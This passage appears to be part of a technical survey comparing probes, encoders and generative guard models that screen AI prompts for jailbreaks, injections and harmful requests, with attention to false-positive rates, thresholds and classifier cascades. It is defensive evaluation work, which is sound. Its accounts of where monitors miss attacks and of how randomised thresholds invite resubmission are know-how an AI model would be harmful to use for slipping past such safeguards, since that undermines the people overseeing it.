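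The target model's own behaviour is a useful baseline for hidden-state probes. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) finds that probes do not beat this baseline at a matched false-alarm rate. It also reproduces Latent Guard, a probe that compares a prompt's hidden state with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. In the original recipe, the harmful examples include requests that the model answered, which could help the probe tell harm from refusal. But safety-trained models answer so few harmful requests that, in 14 of 15 cases, the model had refused at least 95% of the harmful examples. A probe trained this way may mostly repeat the target's refusals.

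### Fine-tuned encoders and larger guards

In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (February 2025), Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM benchmarked 15 defences. They trained a random forest on single words and fine-tuned BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2, a small early language model, using prompts from 18 datasets. They then tested all 15 defences on held-out prompts from those datasets and on prompts from nine others. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published recall, precision and prompt counts.

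| | Recall, training datasets | False positives | Recall, new datasets | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61.8% | 0.1% | 39.6% | 0.02% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 0.5% | 74.7% | 3.1% |
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 0.4% | 91.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 0.3% | 75.5% | 1.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 0.8% | 49.7% | 2.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 1.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |

The distinction between training and new datasets applies only to the first four rows. The two generative guards had their own training data, which may overlap with either group.

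On the new datasets, DeBERTa had recall close to that of Granite Guardian, IBM's own 8-billion-parameter guard, and flagged just over half as many harmless prompts. The test had only 376 harmful prompts from these datasets, so the confidence intervals for the two recall figures overlap. The fine-tuned models needed only 371 to 548 megabytes of memory.

The random forest's recall of 39.6% is harder to judge because its threshold was much stricter than DeBERTa's, flagging about two of 10,327 harmless prompts. A lower threshold would have raised its recall. Its AUROC on the new datasets was 0.951, compared with 0.976 for DeBERTa.

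DeBERTa's recall fell by only five percentage points on the new datasets, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 2.9%. An operator relying on the earlier rate would have blocked about seven times as many harmless prompts as expected.

Zizzo and colleagues give two possible explanations for their results. The public datasets may cover the range of jailbreaks well enough, in which case small classifiers can compete with larger guards while using far less compute. Or larger guards may generalize better, but the available data is too poor to show it.

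Later results for encoders vary widely. The GLiNER Guard encoders came close to WildGuard on English prompts but scored at least 14 points below a newer generative guard on multilingual ones. Fomin tested two prompt-injection detectors based on the same version of DeBERTa. ProtectAI v2 caught none of the direct harmful requests and flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts, while Deepset v2 caught 99.8% of the harmful requests but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Since both started from the same model, the difference must come from their training. The good result for IBM's DeBERTa is therefore evidence only for that classifier and its training data, and other encoders may do much worse.

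*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares 11 generative guards with three small encoders on 79,331 texts. It ranks the models by recall and puts Qwen3Guard first. The next table adds approximate false-positive rates, again calculated from recall and precision. Qwen3Guard appears twice, once for each way of counting its "controversial" label.

| | Parameters | Recall | False positives |
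|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, controversial as unsafe | 4B | 84.0% | 46% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 73.8% | 33% |
| EthicalEye (encoder) | 270M | 60.3% | 36% |
| PoliteGuard (encoder) | 110M | 58.7% | 54% |
| Qwen3Guard, controversial as safe | 4B | 46.8% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 45.5% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 33.3% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 24.9% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT (encoder) | 110M | 15.8% | 10% |

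Recall alone is a poor basis for ranking, because a classifier that flagged every prompt would come first. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard can be compared more fairly because both have a false-positive rate of about 7%, and Qwen3Guard's recall was nearly twice as high. EthicalEye had lower recall and a higher false-positive rate than WildGuard, but the gap is modest for a model one twenty-sixth the size.

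The encoders in this benchmark were built for related tasks such as hate-speech detection, so their results are weak evidence about encoders trained to screen prompts. The false-positive rates are also unusually high. All the harmless texts came from one dataset, and Harsh and colleagues labelled them harmless if an automatic toxicity score was 0.5 or lower. About four-fifths scored above 0.3, so most were borderline.

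### The effect of the harmless prompts

Llorente-Saguer compared his own probe with four released classifiers in April 2026. He used 670 harmful prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and 750 harmless ones. The harmless prompts were 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and the 250 safe questions from XSTest, which resemble harmful requests. All recall figures in the table are at a 1% false-positive rate. The last two columns give the range over the three harmful sources.

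| | AUROC, all prompts | Recall, all prompts | Recall against Alpaca | Recall against XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.7–100% | 97.5–99.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% | 94.4–98.5% | 86.9–92.5% |
| Llorente-Saguer's probe | 0.982 | 79.7% | 59.6–86.7% | 76.9–94.1% |
| Latent Guard (probe) | 0.959 | 57.6% | 49.1–75.7% | 31.0–60.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% | 80.0–95.4% | 14.5–30.5% |

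ShieldGemma caught most harmful prompts when Alpaca set the threshold and less than a third when XSTest did. Its overall AUROC of 0.939 gives little hint of this because AUROC is an average over all pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. Two-thirds of those pairs contain an Alpaca prompt, and ShieldGemma ranked nearly all of them correctly. Averaged over the harmful prompts, its AUROC was about 0.994 against Alpaca and 0.830 against XSTest, which combine to

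(500 × 0.994 + 250 × 0.830) / 750 = 0.939

The threshold depends only on the harmless prompts with the highest scores. A 1% false-positive rate allows seven false alarms among the 750 harmless prompts, and most of these evidently come from the XSTest questions. The threshold therefore has to be higher than almost all of the XSTest scores, and 70% of the harmful prompts score below it.

XSTest is too small to give exact recall figures at this rate, but the weakness is clear because the AUROC, calculated with all 250 XSTest questions, was only 0.76 to 0.86. ShieldGemma might still be adequate for an operator whose users rarely mention alarming subjects.

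Llorente-Saguer's probe shows the opposite pattern, with higher recall against XSTest than against Alpaca. This may be because XSTest consists of questions while most of the harmful prompts are commands, so sentence form could help the probe separate them.

This study timed the probe and the generative guards on different GPUs. The three guards took 50 to 90 milliseconds on an RTX 3090. The probe, run as a standalone classifier, took 26 milliseconds on an RTX 3070 Mobile, a slower laptop GPU. The probe is therefore almost certainly faster, but these timings don't show by how much.

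### The effect of the tester's instructions

A generative guard's score also depends on the instructions the tester gives it. Fomin tried four prompts that told Llama 3.1 8B to act as a classifier. Recall on injections hidden in data ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 18.9%. Young ran five guards with seven templates each. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point.

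In June 2026, Artificial Analysis published a comparison of specialist guards, OpenAI's moderation service and two general-purpose models on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. NVIDIA was a partner in the comparison, and its Nemotron guards are among the models tested. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently, and it has published the instructions for every model so others can repeat the test.

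Artificial Analysis used the developer's template unchanged where there was one. Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard take a policy from the operator, so Artificial Analysis wrote one for each. ShieldGemma's policy covered more than the four categories Google advertises, so its result partly measures performance on a broader task than usual. An operator with a narrower policy might get a different result.

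The main score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the three datasets. This keeps ToxicChat from dominating, but it gives each XSTest prompt about 11 times the influence of a ToxicChat prompt. Each model returned a single verdict, so the test does not compare recall at equal false-positive rates. Artificial Analysis reports recall and specificity separately and concludes that no single guard is best for every product.

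The self-hosted models ran on the same class of GPU, so their delays are comparable. OpenAI's service ran on its own servers, so its delay can't be compared directly with theirs. All the self-hosted models were generative guards or general-purpose language models, so the results can't show whether a design that needs less compute would have done as well.

### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin's leave-one-out test of probes, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. He merged two datasets that shared a system prompt, then held out each of the resulting 17 in turn.

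With ordinary cross-validation, AUROC was at least 0.996 on all four language models. With whole datasets held out, it fell to 0.920 on Gemma-3-27B, 0.912 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.845 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 0.829 on Qwen-3.5-2B.

The losses varied greatly between datasets. The next table compares the Llama probe's accuracy on each dataset when the rest of that dataset was in the training data and when the whole dataset was left out.

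| Dataset | Content | Same dataset in training | Dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, injections, harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Office emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Injections, harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Injections, harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

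The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little. The drops of 17 to 25 points are too large to come from sampling alone.

Fomin attributes the gap to clues about which dataset a prompt came from, since 11 of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. A second classifier identified the dataset from the same hidden states 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

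To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. He fitted a classifier to the features and computed how well each one's weight survived:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ without dataset i / wⱼ with all datasets)

If rⱼ is close to 1, feature j is useful whichever dataset is removed. If it is below 0.5, the feature lost more than half its weight when one particular dataset was removed, and Fomin counts it as a shortcut. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma.

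When Fomin deleted the 14 shortcuts he had found on Llama, average AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. He therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst removed the directions in the hidden states that best identified the dataset, which suggests that some of those directions also help the probe detect attacks.

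Even this test may be too easy when two datasets resemble each other. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, and accuracy on them fell from 71% when Fomin left one at a time out of training to 45% when he left out both. Results on one language model also did not reliably predict results on another. On InjecAgent, a set of injection attacks against agents, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B. A probe's performance on new traffic therefore remains uncertain even after this kind of test.

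### Probes and released guards at equal false-positive rates

Fomin also compared the Llama probe with Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and an ordinary Llama 3.1 model prompted to act as a judge. The probe was never trained on the dataset used to test it. In each pair of rows below, the probe's threshold gives it the same false-positive rate as the guard in the row above.

| | False positives | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injection | Password extraction |
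|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (encoder) | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (generative) | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

For a prompt gateway, the first two types of attack matter most. Llama Guard 3 was much better than the probe at detecting direct harmful requests, but the probe caught nearly twice as many jailbreaks. An operator who expects both could reasonably want both classifiers.

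Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections (instructions hidden in emails or other data) at a 0.4% false-positive rate, while the probe caught 20.5%. The probe did better than Prompt Guard 2 only at the higher false-positive rates in the table. These results contradict Fomin's summary, in which the probe leads all three alternatives on indirect injection.

The 100% for password extraction is also doubtful. Every prompt in that collection has the same system prompt, which forbids the model to reveal a password. Prompt Guard 2 received it together with the user's text and may have reacted to the system prompt alone. ProtectAI v2 and Deepset v2 also scored 100%. The collection has no harmless prompts with the same system prompt, so the test can't show whether Prompt Guard 2 detected the attacks or only reacted to the system prompt.

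The probe had an advantage over the guards, which Fomin used as released. Its training data never included the dataset being tested, but usually included other datasets with the same type of attack. Fine-tuning an encoder on the same datasets as the probe would give a closer comparison.

### Published prompts and newly written ones

Guard developers rely on a small group of public test sets. *GLiGuard* and *ConsisGuard* (2026) each use five for prompts, and both include OpenAI's moderation set, HarmBench, WildGuardTest and a version of Aegis. Such sets can leak into training data. Even without a leak, developers who compare many versions of a guard on the same sets will tend to keep the version that scores best on those sets. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which compares a hidden-state method with four guards, includes a guard from the Aegis project to test it on the project's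 own benchmark.

Young tested ten guards in November 2025 on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones, and reported the difference in accuracy for nine. Qwen3Guard had the largest drop, from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. He attributes the drops to overfitting on public benchmarks and possibly to test prompts in the training data.

However, 500 of the published prompts were harmless and only 10 of the new ones were. A guard that passes almost everything would therefore look accurate on the published prompts and poor on the new ones, even if it detected harmful prompts equally well in both sets. The last two columns below correct for this by using Young's totals to estimate recall on the harmful prompts alone. The estimates are ranges because each guard could have passed anywhere from zero to ten of the new harmless prompts.

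| | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Recall, published | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
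| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The three guards with the best results on published prompts lost 30 to 60 points of recall. The larger Llama Guard 3's recall barely changed, although its accuracy fell by 26 points. Young recommends Granite Guardian 3.2 for its small gap between the two sets, but its recall was only about 50% on both.

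The new prompts were also harder. Young wrote most of them as requests with a plausible professional reason and no openly harmful words. A guard could miss these even if it had never been trained on the published prompts, and Young concedes that he can't prove contamination. A better test would add new requests as direct as the old ones. If recall fell on those too, memorization would be a more likely explanation.

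Young counted a response as wrong if his software could not find a verdict in it. The guards Nemotron Safety and Granite Guardian 3.2 answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, respectively. A gateway that blocks whenever the verdict is missing would have stopped those prompts, so its recall could be higher than the recall in the table.

In *GuardNet* (2026), ProtectAI v2 had a perfect F1 on a test set that overlaps with public data and an F1 of zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. The zero is what one would expect from a detector used for the wrong task, because ProtectAI v2 is a prompt-injection detector and the harmful half of the JailbreakBench prompts consists of plain requests. In Fomin's test, it also caught no plain harmful requests, but it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks. *GuardNet* instead treats the gap between the two F1 scores as evidence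 of memorization.

WildGuard's near-perfect result in Llorente-Saguer's comparison needs a similar check. He names its training set, WildGuardTrain, but doesn't report searching it for prompts that also appear in the tests. AdvBench and XSTest were public before WildGuard's release, so copies could have entered the training data. Like XSTest, WildGuardTrain also includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, in this case written by machine. This could give WildGuard an advantage on XSTest even if its training included no XSTest prompts.

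WildGuard's recall was lower in other tests. It caught 74% of the harmful texts in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, while flagging a third of the harmless ones, and at most 44% of Young's new harmful prompts. To find out whether overlap with the training data raised its score on Llorente-Saguer's 1,420 test prompts, a tester could search WildGuardTrain for all of them, remove any matches and recalculate the scores. Until then, 99.6% recall is best read as an upper limit on what an operator can expect.

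### Which designs have met in the same test

None of these comparisons includes all four designs. The IBM benchmark has no probe, and Fomin's has no shallow classifier. Fomin has released his evaluation code, so the easiest way to compare all four would be to add a word-count classifier and a newly fine-tuned encoder to his test. The table also includes comparisons from earlier sections, such as Chen's test on compliance questions and the Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues.

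| Designs | Compared on the same prompts by | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow classifier and encoder guard | Zizzo and colleagues; Shire and Kim; Chen | Recall at equal false-positive rates on new datasets |
| Shallow classifier and probe | Ronchetti, with nearest-neighbour versions of both | Trained classifiers, with whole datasets held out |
| Shallow classifier and generative guard | Zizzo and colleagues | Guards released since February 2025 |
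| Encoder guard and probe | Fomin, at equal false-positive rates for Prompt Guard 2 | An encoder trained on the same data as the probe |
| Encoder guard and generative guard | Zizzo and colleagues; Harsh and colleagues; Minko and colleagues; *GLiGuard* | Equal false-positive rates, and prompts that are new to both |
| Probe and generative guard | Llorente-Saguer and Fomin, at equal false-positive rates; *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*; Kramár and colleagues, with prompted Gemini models | Delay on the same GPU, and current guards on held-out datasets |
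| All four | No one | A single test with shared training data, held-out datasets and the same hardware |

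## Setting thresholds and chaining classifiers

Most public test sets contain a much larger share of harmful prompts than a real service receives. A false-positive rate that looks small in a test can therefore produce far more false alarms than correct detections in deployment. The operator has to set the threshold for the service's own traffic, and may want a second classifier to check the prompts that the first one flags.

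### False alarms when harmful prompts are rare

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, and its gateway has 90% recall. It catches 900 harmful prompts in every row of the table below.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 64% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90% |

With a 1% false-positive rate, about eleven of every twelve flagged prompts are harmless. The general formula is

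precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of prompts that are harmful, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. Precision reaches 50% when F is about equal to πR, which is 0.09% here. As a rule of thumb, most flags are wrong unless the false-positive rate is below the share of harmful prompts.

The table keeps recall at 90%, but a stricter threshold usually lowers recall. The MTK detector described earlier caught 17.4% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, so on this traffic it would stop 174 harmful prompts and 9,990 harmless ones.

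Rates this low are also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.05%, a tester needs roughly 6,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms, and XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts. Real traffic is a better source, and reviewers need to label only the prompts the gateway flags. If it flags 1,400 of a million prompts and reviewers find that 500 of those are harmless, the false-positive rate is about 0.05%. Measuring recall still requires a separate set of known attacks.

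### Choosing a threshold from the cost of errors

An operator can choose a threshold by deciding how bad each kind of error is. If a missed harmful prompt costs c_m and a false alarm costs c_f, the expected cost per prompt at threshold t is

cost(t) = π × c_m × (1 − R(t)) + (1 − π) × c_f × F(t)

The operator computes this for many thresholds on validation prompts and keeps the cheapest. If the classifier's probabilities are calibrated to real traffic, there is a shortcut. Blocking a prompt with probability of harm p is worthwhile when p × c_m exceeds (1 − p) × c_f, so the threshold is

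p* = c_f / (c_f + c_m)

Kramár and colleagues chose weights for Gemini of 50 for ordinary false alarms and 5 for missed attacks. With these weights, one missed attack in the example above counts as much as about 100 ordinary false alarms, even though the false-alarm weight is ten times larger. This is because the weights multiply error rates, and the two rates cover very different numbers of prompts. One percentage point of the miss rate is 10 prompts, while one point of the false-positive rate is 9,990. If harmful prompts were ten times rarer, a miss would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms under the same weights.

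With a ratio of 100 to 1, p* is about 1%, so a gateway calibrated to this traffic should block a prompt even if it is 99% likely to be harmless. A classifier calibrated on a test set that is half harmful would give the same prompt a score of 0.91, because odds of 10 to 1 on the balanced set correspond to odds of 10 to 999 on real traffic. An operator who reads 0.91 as "91% likely to be harmful" would greatly overestimate how often the gateway is right to block.

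Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the first setting missed too many attacks. The table shows the effect on the rolling-means probe they selected for further tests.

| | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **False positives** | | |
| Ordinary prompts, short | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary prompts, long | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Security questions, short | 2.01% | 6.71% |
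| **Missed attacks** | | |
| Short | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Long | 9.96% | 3.03% |
| Automated red-teaming | 69.61% | 42.46% |

The weights may also have changed which of the 100 trained probes the team kept, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

For the million prompts, the heavier weight stops 81 more harmful prompts and adds about 4,900 false alarms, or about 60 for each additional attack stopped. These figures use only the rates for short ordinary prompts and short attacks. The trade is worthwhile at a weight of 5, where a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, but not at a weight of 1, where it counts as much as 20. An operator who finds it hard to choose a weight can instead decide how many legitimate users it is acceptable to turn away to stop one more attack.

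The low weight of 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions suits a general chatbot, where few people ask them. It would suit a security company poorly, because the chosen setting flags about one in 15 of its users' ordinary questions. The validation data contained no such questions, so their weight affected the final test score but not the threshold. An operator with many users in a sensitive field should add those users' harmless prompts to the validation set and weight them as ordinary traffic.

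### A cascade with two thresholds

With a single threshold, the gateway has to pass or block even the prompts it is least sure about. A cascade uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the score s of a cheap first classifier:

- If s ≤ τ₁, the prompt passes to the target model.
- If s is between τ₁ and τ₂, a more expensive classifier decides.
- If s ≥ τ₂, the gateway blocks the prompt.

The expected cost per prompt is

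c₁ + d × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and d is the share of prompts that go to the second one. The recall of the whole cascade is

R = B + D × R₂

where B is the share of harmful prompts that the first classifier blocks outright, D is the share it sends on, and R₂ is the second classifier's recall on those.

The second classifier never receives a harmful prompt that the first one clears, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the share of harmful prompts that the first one blocks or sends on. Suppose the first classifier blocks nothing and sends on 95% of harmful prompts, and the second catches 90% of those. Recall is then 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. A perfect second classifier would raise it only to 95%.

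False alarms shrink in the same way. If the first classifier also passes on 5% of the harmless prompts in the example, and the second flags 1% of those, the chain flags 0.05% of all harmless prompts.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive at the gateway | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Go to the second classifier | 950 | 49,950 |
| Blocked | 855 | about 500 |

The first classifier flags 5% of harmless prompts and the second flags 1% of the harmless prompts it receives, so the overall false-positive rate is 0.05%. If the first classifier uses 1 unit of compute per prompt and the second uses 100, the cascade uses an average of 6.1 units per prompt, compared with 100 for running the second classifier on every prompt.

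These numbers are accurate only if the second classifier's error rates were measured on the kind of prompts it actually receives. The harmless prompts that reach it have already been flagged by the first classifier, so its false-positive rate on them will usually be higher than on ordinary traffic. If both classifiers react to the same alarming words, the second will repeat many of the first one's mistakes. The operator should therefore run the validation set through the first classifier and measure the second one's error rates on the prompts the first one flags.

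The lower threshold, τ₁, deserves the most care because a harmful prompt that scores below it never reaches the second classifier. A sensible way to set it is to use the score exceeded by 95% or 99% of harmful validation prompts, including disguised ones, and then check whether the operator can handle the resulting share of escalated traffic. In the example, only about one in 19,000 cleared prompts is harmful, so random checks would rarely find one and the operator has to test with known attacks.

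Kramár and colleagues choose the two thresholds together. They start by sending every validation prompt to the second classifier. They then let the first classifier decide prompts from either end of the score range, each time taking the group that adds the least weighted error per call saved. An operator might have these options, with a miss counting as 100 false alarms:

| Let the first classifier | Calls saved | Added errors | Added cost per call saved |
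|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the lowest scores | 900,000 | 20 misses | 0.002 false alarms |
| Block the highest scores | 500 | 25 false alarms | 0.05 false alarms |
| Clear the next-lowest scores | 50,000 | 30 misses | 0.06 false alarms |

The operator would work down the table and stop when the next saving was no longer worth the errors it would add. To meet a budget that falls between two steps, the operator could choose at random between two pairs of thresholds. But Kramár and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit the randomness by resending a prompt until it passes.

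### Anthropic's probe and classifier cascade

Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades to reduce the compute needed for Anthropic's joint classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. The first cascade screened all traffic with a model that used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier. The team set its threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The cascade therefore needs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of the second stage alone. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so sending less traffic to the second would save little.

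The production version, described in January 2026, replaces the small model with a linear probe on the target's hidden states. The probe takes almost no compute, so nearly all the remaining computation comes from the second stage. The table gives compute relative to the older system with separate prompt and answer classifiers.

| | Joint classifier | First cascade | Production cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
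| Relative compute | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Traffic sent to second stage | no second stage | about 10% | about 5.5% |
| Production traffic refused | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Red-teaming queries | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |

The production cascade uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the joint classifier. A newer second-stage model and a faster serving pipeline had already cut compute threefold, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 14. The eightfold saving over the first cascade is close to the formula's prediction of 0.43 / 0.055 = 7.8.

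The second stage is a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It does not replace the probe's verdict. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the two scores before converting them into a probability:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −3, z is −0.25. Averaging helps when two classifiers make different mistakes. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the scores of the probe and an external classifier agreed less closely than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe and classifier also let through fewer attacks than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights in this experiment on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well.

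In a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the system scored live queries without acting on them. Out of every million queries, the probe escalated about 55,000 and the system would have refused about 500 (0.05%), so fewer than one in 100 escalations would have ended in a refusal. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the false-positive rate could be lower. The first cascade had a lower refusal rate, 0.036%, but the team measured it in its first week of use, when traffic may have been different.

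Cunningham and colleagues describe the production cascade as the most robust of their systems, but the vulnerability counts are too small to establish that. If both cascades had the same underlying rate of vulnerabilities, the newer one would still have at most one of the six about half the time. A more cautious reading is that the large saving came without a visible loss of protection. The paper also reports that experts outside the bounty programme found jailbreaks for the first cascade that worked across the target questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

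The production cascade's probe needs the target model's hidden states, so it can run only once the target starts reading the prompt. The cascade also keeps checking while the target writes its answer. An operator could use a similar cascade to screen prompts before the target reads them by running the probe on a separate small model, but would have to measure the escalation and refusal rates again.

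Each additional stage can also fail. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that infrastructure bugs could create effective jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system from end to end. In a cascade, this should include testing what happens when the second classifier times out or returns nothing. The operator has to decide in advance whether the gateway then passes or blocks the prompt.

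### Google DeepMind's probe and language-model cascade

Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies the prompts it scores very low or very high, and Flash classifies the rest. They report that the combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone.

The paper describes a cascade that defers to Flash "8% of the time" and one that beats Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its inference cost. These figures probably describe different settings. If all calls cost about the same, deferring 8% of prompts costs about one-twelfth as much as sending everything to Flash, whereas a cascade at one-fiftieth of the cost could defer at most 2%. The 8% figure belongs to the setting with the lowest error, but a cheaper setting could still do better than Flash alone.

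An appendix gives a third figure, saying that the "8%" setting defers about 3% of queries. Long prompts cost more to process, so 3% of queries might account for 8% of the cost, but the paper doesn't give this explanation. By all three figures, fewer than one prompt in ten goes to Flash.

The gain in accuracy is much less certain than the saving. Kramár and colleagues caution that most of the settings they compare have overlapping confidence intervals. For the probe, the interval shows how much the error might change if the team trained another 100 probes and picked the best. For Flash, it reflects only the limited size of the test set. To get an interval for the cascade, they approximate its error as

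(1 − f) × probe error + f × Flash error

where f is the share deferred. With the published errors of 2.64% and 2.04% and f at 8%, this gives 2.59%. Such an average always lies between the two errors, so it can't account for a cascade that beats both. Any real improvement has to come from deferring the prompts that the probe is most likely to get wrong. The plotted results also come from a sweep of thresholds on the test data, which tends to flatter the best setting.

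Two findings are still useful to an operator. Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, although the comparison ignored the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens. Sending more prompts to the language model eventually raised the error, evidently because the probe is right about some extreme cases that the language model gets wrong. Spending more on the second stage can therefore make the gateway less accurate.

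### COGNIT-Guard's delay with and without the cascade

COGNIT-Guard, the gateway for Chinese compliance questions, is a cascade that runs before the target model. A word-count classifier on an ordinary processor handles each prompt first. If neither label reaches a confidence of 0.70, the prompt goes to the fine-tuned encoder on a Huawei accelerator. This corresponds to thresholds of τ₁ = 0.30 and τ₂ = 0.70.

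Chen timed the cascade on 130 prompts, of which the first classifier settled 123.

| | Share of prompts | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier only | 94.62% | 38.91 ms |
| Both classifiers | 5.38% | 89.48 ms |
| Average | | 41.63 ms |

The longer delay is the sum of 38.91 milliseconds for the first classifier, 28.80 for sending the prompt to the accelerator and 21.77 for the encoder.

The encoder alone takes 21.77 milliseconds, so the "fast" first stage is slower than the model it is supposed to spare. The cascade saves time only if every prompt sent straight to the encoder would also incur the 28.80 milliseconds of dispatch. That would take 50.57 milliseconds, and the cascade would save about 9. The break-even point is a dispatch time of

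38.91 / 0.9462 − 21.77 = 19.4 ms

Copying the data to the accelerator takes only 0.82 milliseconds. Most of the dispatch time is spent passing an unbatched request between two programs on the same machine, and an engineer might be able to shorten that. If dispatch takes less than 19.4 milliseconds, sending everything to the encoder is faster than chaining the classifiers and avoids the first classifier's mistakes.

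The average also hides long waits for some users. Chen chooses the threshold so that the average delay stays within a limit, and gives 50 milliseconds as a typical limit for a gateway, but one prompt in 19 took nearly 90 milliseconds. An operator who has promised a maximum delay should apply the limit to the 95th or 99th percentile of delays.

The paper's shorter figure of 14.27 milliseconds comes from an offline calculation at a threshold of 0.80. It assumes that the word-count features are already available, which reduces the first stage to 10.50 milliseconds. It also seems to leave out the first stage's time for escalated prompts, which must go through that stage too. The last column below adds that time back. Accuracy and false positives are based on 635 prompts, 238 of them harmless.

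| Confidence threshold | Sent to encoder | Accuracy | False positives | Published delay | Delay with both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 100% | 98.90% | 0.42% | 21.76 ms | 21.76 ms |
| 0.90 | 61.3% | 98.58% | 0% | 17.40 ms | 23.84 ms |
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 98.58% | 0% | 14.27 ms | 17.83 ms |
| 0.70 | 8.3% | 97.32% | 2.52% | 11.47 ms | 12.31 ms |
| First classifier only | 0% | 97.17% | 2.52% | 10.50 ms | 10.50 ms |

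At the live test's threshold of 0.70, the cascade flagged six of the 238 harmless prompts, while the encoder alone flagged one. The cascade escalated so few prompts that it was barely more accurate than the word-count classifier.

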